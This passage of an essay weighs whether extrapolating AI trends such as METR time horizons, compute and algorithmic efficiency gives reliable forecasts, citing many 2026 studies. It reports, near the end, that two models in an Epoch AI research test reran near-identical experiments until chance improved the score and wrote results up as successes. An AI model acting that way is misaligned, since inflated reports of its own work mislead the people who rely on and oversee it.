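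Her solar example is a little awkward for this advice. Piper also says that the IEA would have done better just to draw a straight trend line, and the IEA has plenty of energy experts. So people with detailed knowledge can forecast worse than a straight line does. Whether a straight line is good enough depends on how far the forecast goes past the data, whether the data could reveal a ceiling, whether the causes of growth can continue, and whether the chart measures what people care about.

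### How far past the data

The baby forecast uses one doubling to predict 39 more, so its ratio of predicted to past doublings is 39. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute rose by 4.5 to six orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he projects about five more by the end of 2027, a ratio of about one. Even dividing his highest projection (six) by his lowest estimate of past growth (4.5) gives only 1.3.

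A forecast can still be wrong at a ratio of one, when it predicts only as many doublings as have been observed. The baby forecast uses one observed doubling to predict a second by six months. It puts the boy at 30 pounds, while the median boy that age weighs 17.

Extrapolation also becomes less reliable as the forecast moves further from what models can do now. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks it can't do at all. In 2024, AI couldn't run a research project. Extrapolating the baby's growth overestimates its weight, but according to the essay, a forecaster who only extends existing trends will underestimate AI's impact, because most of the future economic gains should come from tasks that AI can't yet do.

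### Room under the ceiling

The logistic equation shows why a good fit to early data says so little about where growth will end. For a quantity W with a ceiling K, it gives a proportional growth rate of

r × (1 − W/K),

which falls in step with the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, growth is 10% slower than it was at the start. If the doubling time was T at first, it is now T/(1 − W/K). The table starts from seven months, the doubling time that METR first found for time horizons.

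| Share of ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 months | 100-fold |
| 5% | 7.4 months | 20-fold |
| 10% | 7.8 months | 10-fold |
| 20% | 8.8 months | 5-fold |
| 50% | 14 months | 2-fold |

Between the first row and the third, the doubling time lengthens by a tenth and the remaining growth shrinks by a factor of ten. A forecaster would need to measure the doubling time more precisely than METR can to tell those two situations apart. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a drop of 18% with no change in the models.

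*All exponentials are eventually s-curves* observes that people who draw an S-curve tend to put the present at its halfway point, when it may be at the 1% mark. The post concludes that such a curve is hardly more informative than saying that growth will stop at some unknown time.

Recent AI data don't fit a single logistic curve, because the proportional growth rate of a logistic curve can only fall. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This faster growth suggests that its causes changed, but doesn't prove that the ceiling is far away.

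### Chips and algorithms

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues for looking at what causes a trend. If Tesla's growth in its fastest few years continued for long enough, the company would take over the world economy. We don't believe that will happen, because we know what would stop it. The post says the answer to whether AI trends will continue "is not in the chart" either.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for effective compute assumed that computing power and algorithms would each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold growth. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total installed has grown faster, by about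 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is close to Aschenbrenner's assumption, but if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to that rate too.

Better algorithms seem to have made up the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or 0.8 orders of magnitude. Adding 0.4 for chips gives 1.2 a year, slightly more than the 1.0 that Aschenbrenner assumed. The sum is rough because the chip figure reflects worldwide sales, not the computing power used for any one model. But it shows how the total can keep rising while one component slows. At sixfold a year, algorithms alone would double effective compute every 4.6 months.

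Anthropic's figures support this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's range for GPT-4, 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25, so those models had at most about 12 times GPT-4's training compute. If training compute had grown by half an order of magnitude a year since 2022, they would have had about 100 times as much as GPT-4. A sceptic who correctly predicted this shortfall in 2024 would still have been wrong to expect AI progress to stall because of it.

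The two components aren't independent, though. Many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design might improve efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run and by four times in one 100,000 times larger. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A long slowdown in chips would therefore probably slow algorithms as well.

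Log-perplexity also began to fall faster in early 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

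*METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending, but a limit on reinforcement learning doesn't limit gains made earlier in training. But OpenAI tested the models on text from its own codebase, and the steep line covers less than a year, so extending it for a decade would be very close to what the parent in the joke did.

### Twenty months of time horizons

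METR's time horizons allow a fair test, because METR published the trend before anyone knew the result. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a doubling time of seven months. Twenty months later, in November 2026, the forecast is

1 hour × 2^(20/7) = 7.2 hours.

METR's report from that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The straight line was too low by a factor of nearly four.

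This was a short extrapolation. Horizons had doubled about eleven times since GPT-2, and the forecast added fewer than three doublings, about a quarter as many. It was still too low by almost two doublings, whereas the joke is about a forecast that is far too high.

Much depended on which stretch of the past a forecaster chose to extend. The table starts each forecast from one hour in March 2025.

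| Doubling time | Source | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, March 2025 | 7 hours |
| 185 days | ryan_greenblatt's figure for 2024 | 10 hours |
| 135 days | ryan_greenblatt's figure for 2025 | 23 hours |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 figure for the period since 2024 | 115 hours |

The third row comes closest, but nobody had that figure in March 2025. The paper warned that growth might have sped up recently, but even forecasters who took the warning seriously would have had no good way to choose between ten hours and a hundred.

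METR also switched to longer tasks, which makes the 27 hours hard to compare with earlier results. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so few were difficult enough to measure the best models. Comparing the 16 hours of May 2026 with the 27 hours of November gives a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's own figure. This probably reflects the change of tasks more than the pace of progress, but the size of the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact factor of four.

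Marcus and Davis's objection that a different set of tasks would give a different number applies fully here. Nguyen and Fithian's objection applies less, because it concerns tasks of up to 30 minutes and the tasks in this test take from one to 27 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also note that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of its 228 earlier tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, so some of the horizontal distances between easy and hard tasks are partly guesswork.

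The acceleration doesn't seem to be an artefact of METR's tasks alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks into one scale. That was above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast for 2026 or 2027 hasn't shown up yet either, since doubling every 3.6 months is the same tenfold growth a year that the post described.

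### Long tasks and new ideas

None of this shows how long a horizon an automated researcher needs. Yudkowsky objected to Aschenbrenner's chart on the grounds that nobody knows how far up the axis human-level research is, and the same objection applies to a carefully measured axis. Measuring hours of work instead of compute makes the required level easier to describe, but it is still unknown.

The gap between test tasks and ordinary work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's data and Epoch's index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

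A constant gap, even one that large, would not change the doubling time. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short record for concluding that the trend is wrong. An 80% success rate is also very sensitive to impossible assignments, because no model can reach it if a quarter of the jobs employees hand over can't be done. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Impossible assignments could explain part of the gap, but they wouldn't by themselves explain slower growth.

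Tests of research itself matter most for Aschenbrenner's forecast. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks but do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

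*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test by Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, but no internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The benchmark was a method recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

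Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look like successes. Two newer models didn't fully match the human method either, even though the published version was probably in their training data, so coming up with the idea isn't the only difficulty.

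This is strong evidence that the automated researcher has not yet arrived, but weaker evidence about 2027. Epoch AI tested only one problem, and it compared the models with a human project that had succeeded, though many human attempts at a new training method presumably fail. Owen and Bye themselves call progress "exceptionally fast" and say the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

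A model can speed up research without being able to do it alone. METR examined this from inside Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further.

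If that is right, the trend differs from a baby's growth because AI now helps to produce its own growth. In response, Lifland and colleagues, who work on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, moved their dates earlier. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. That is close to Aschenbrenner's original date. But their update relies heavily on METR's estimate, and METR wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 times to three times. Outsiders can't narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
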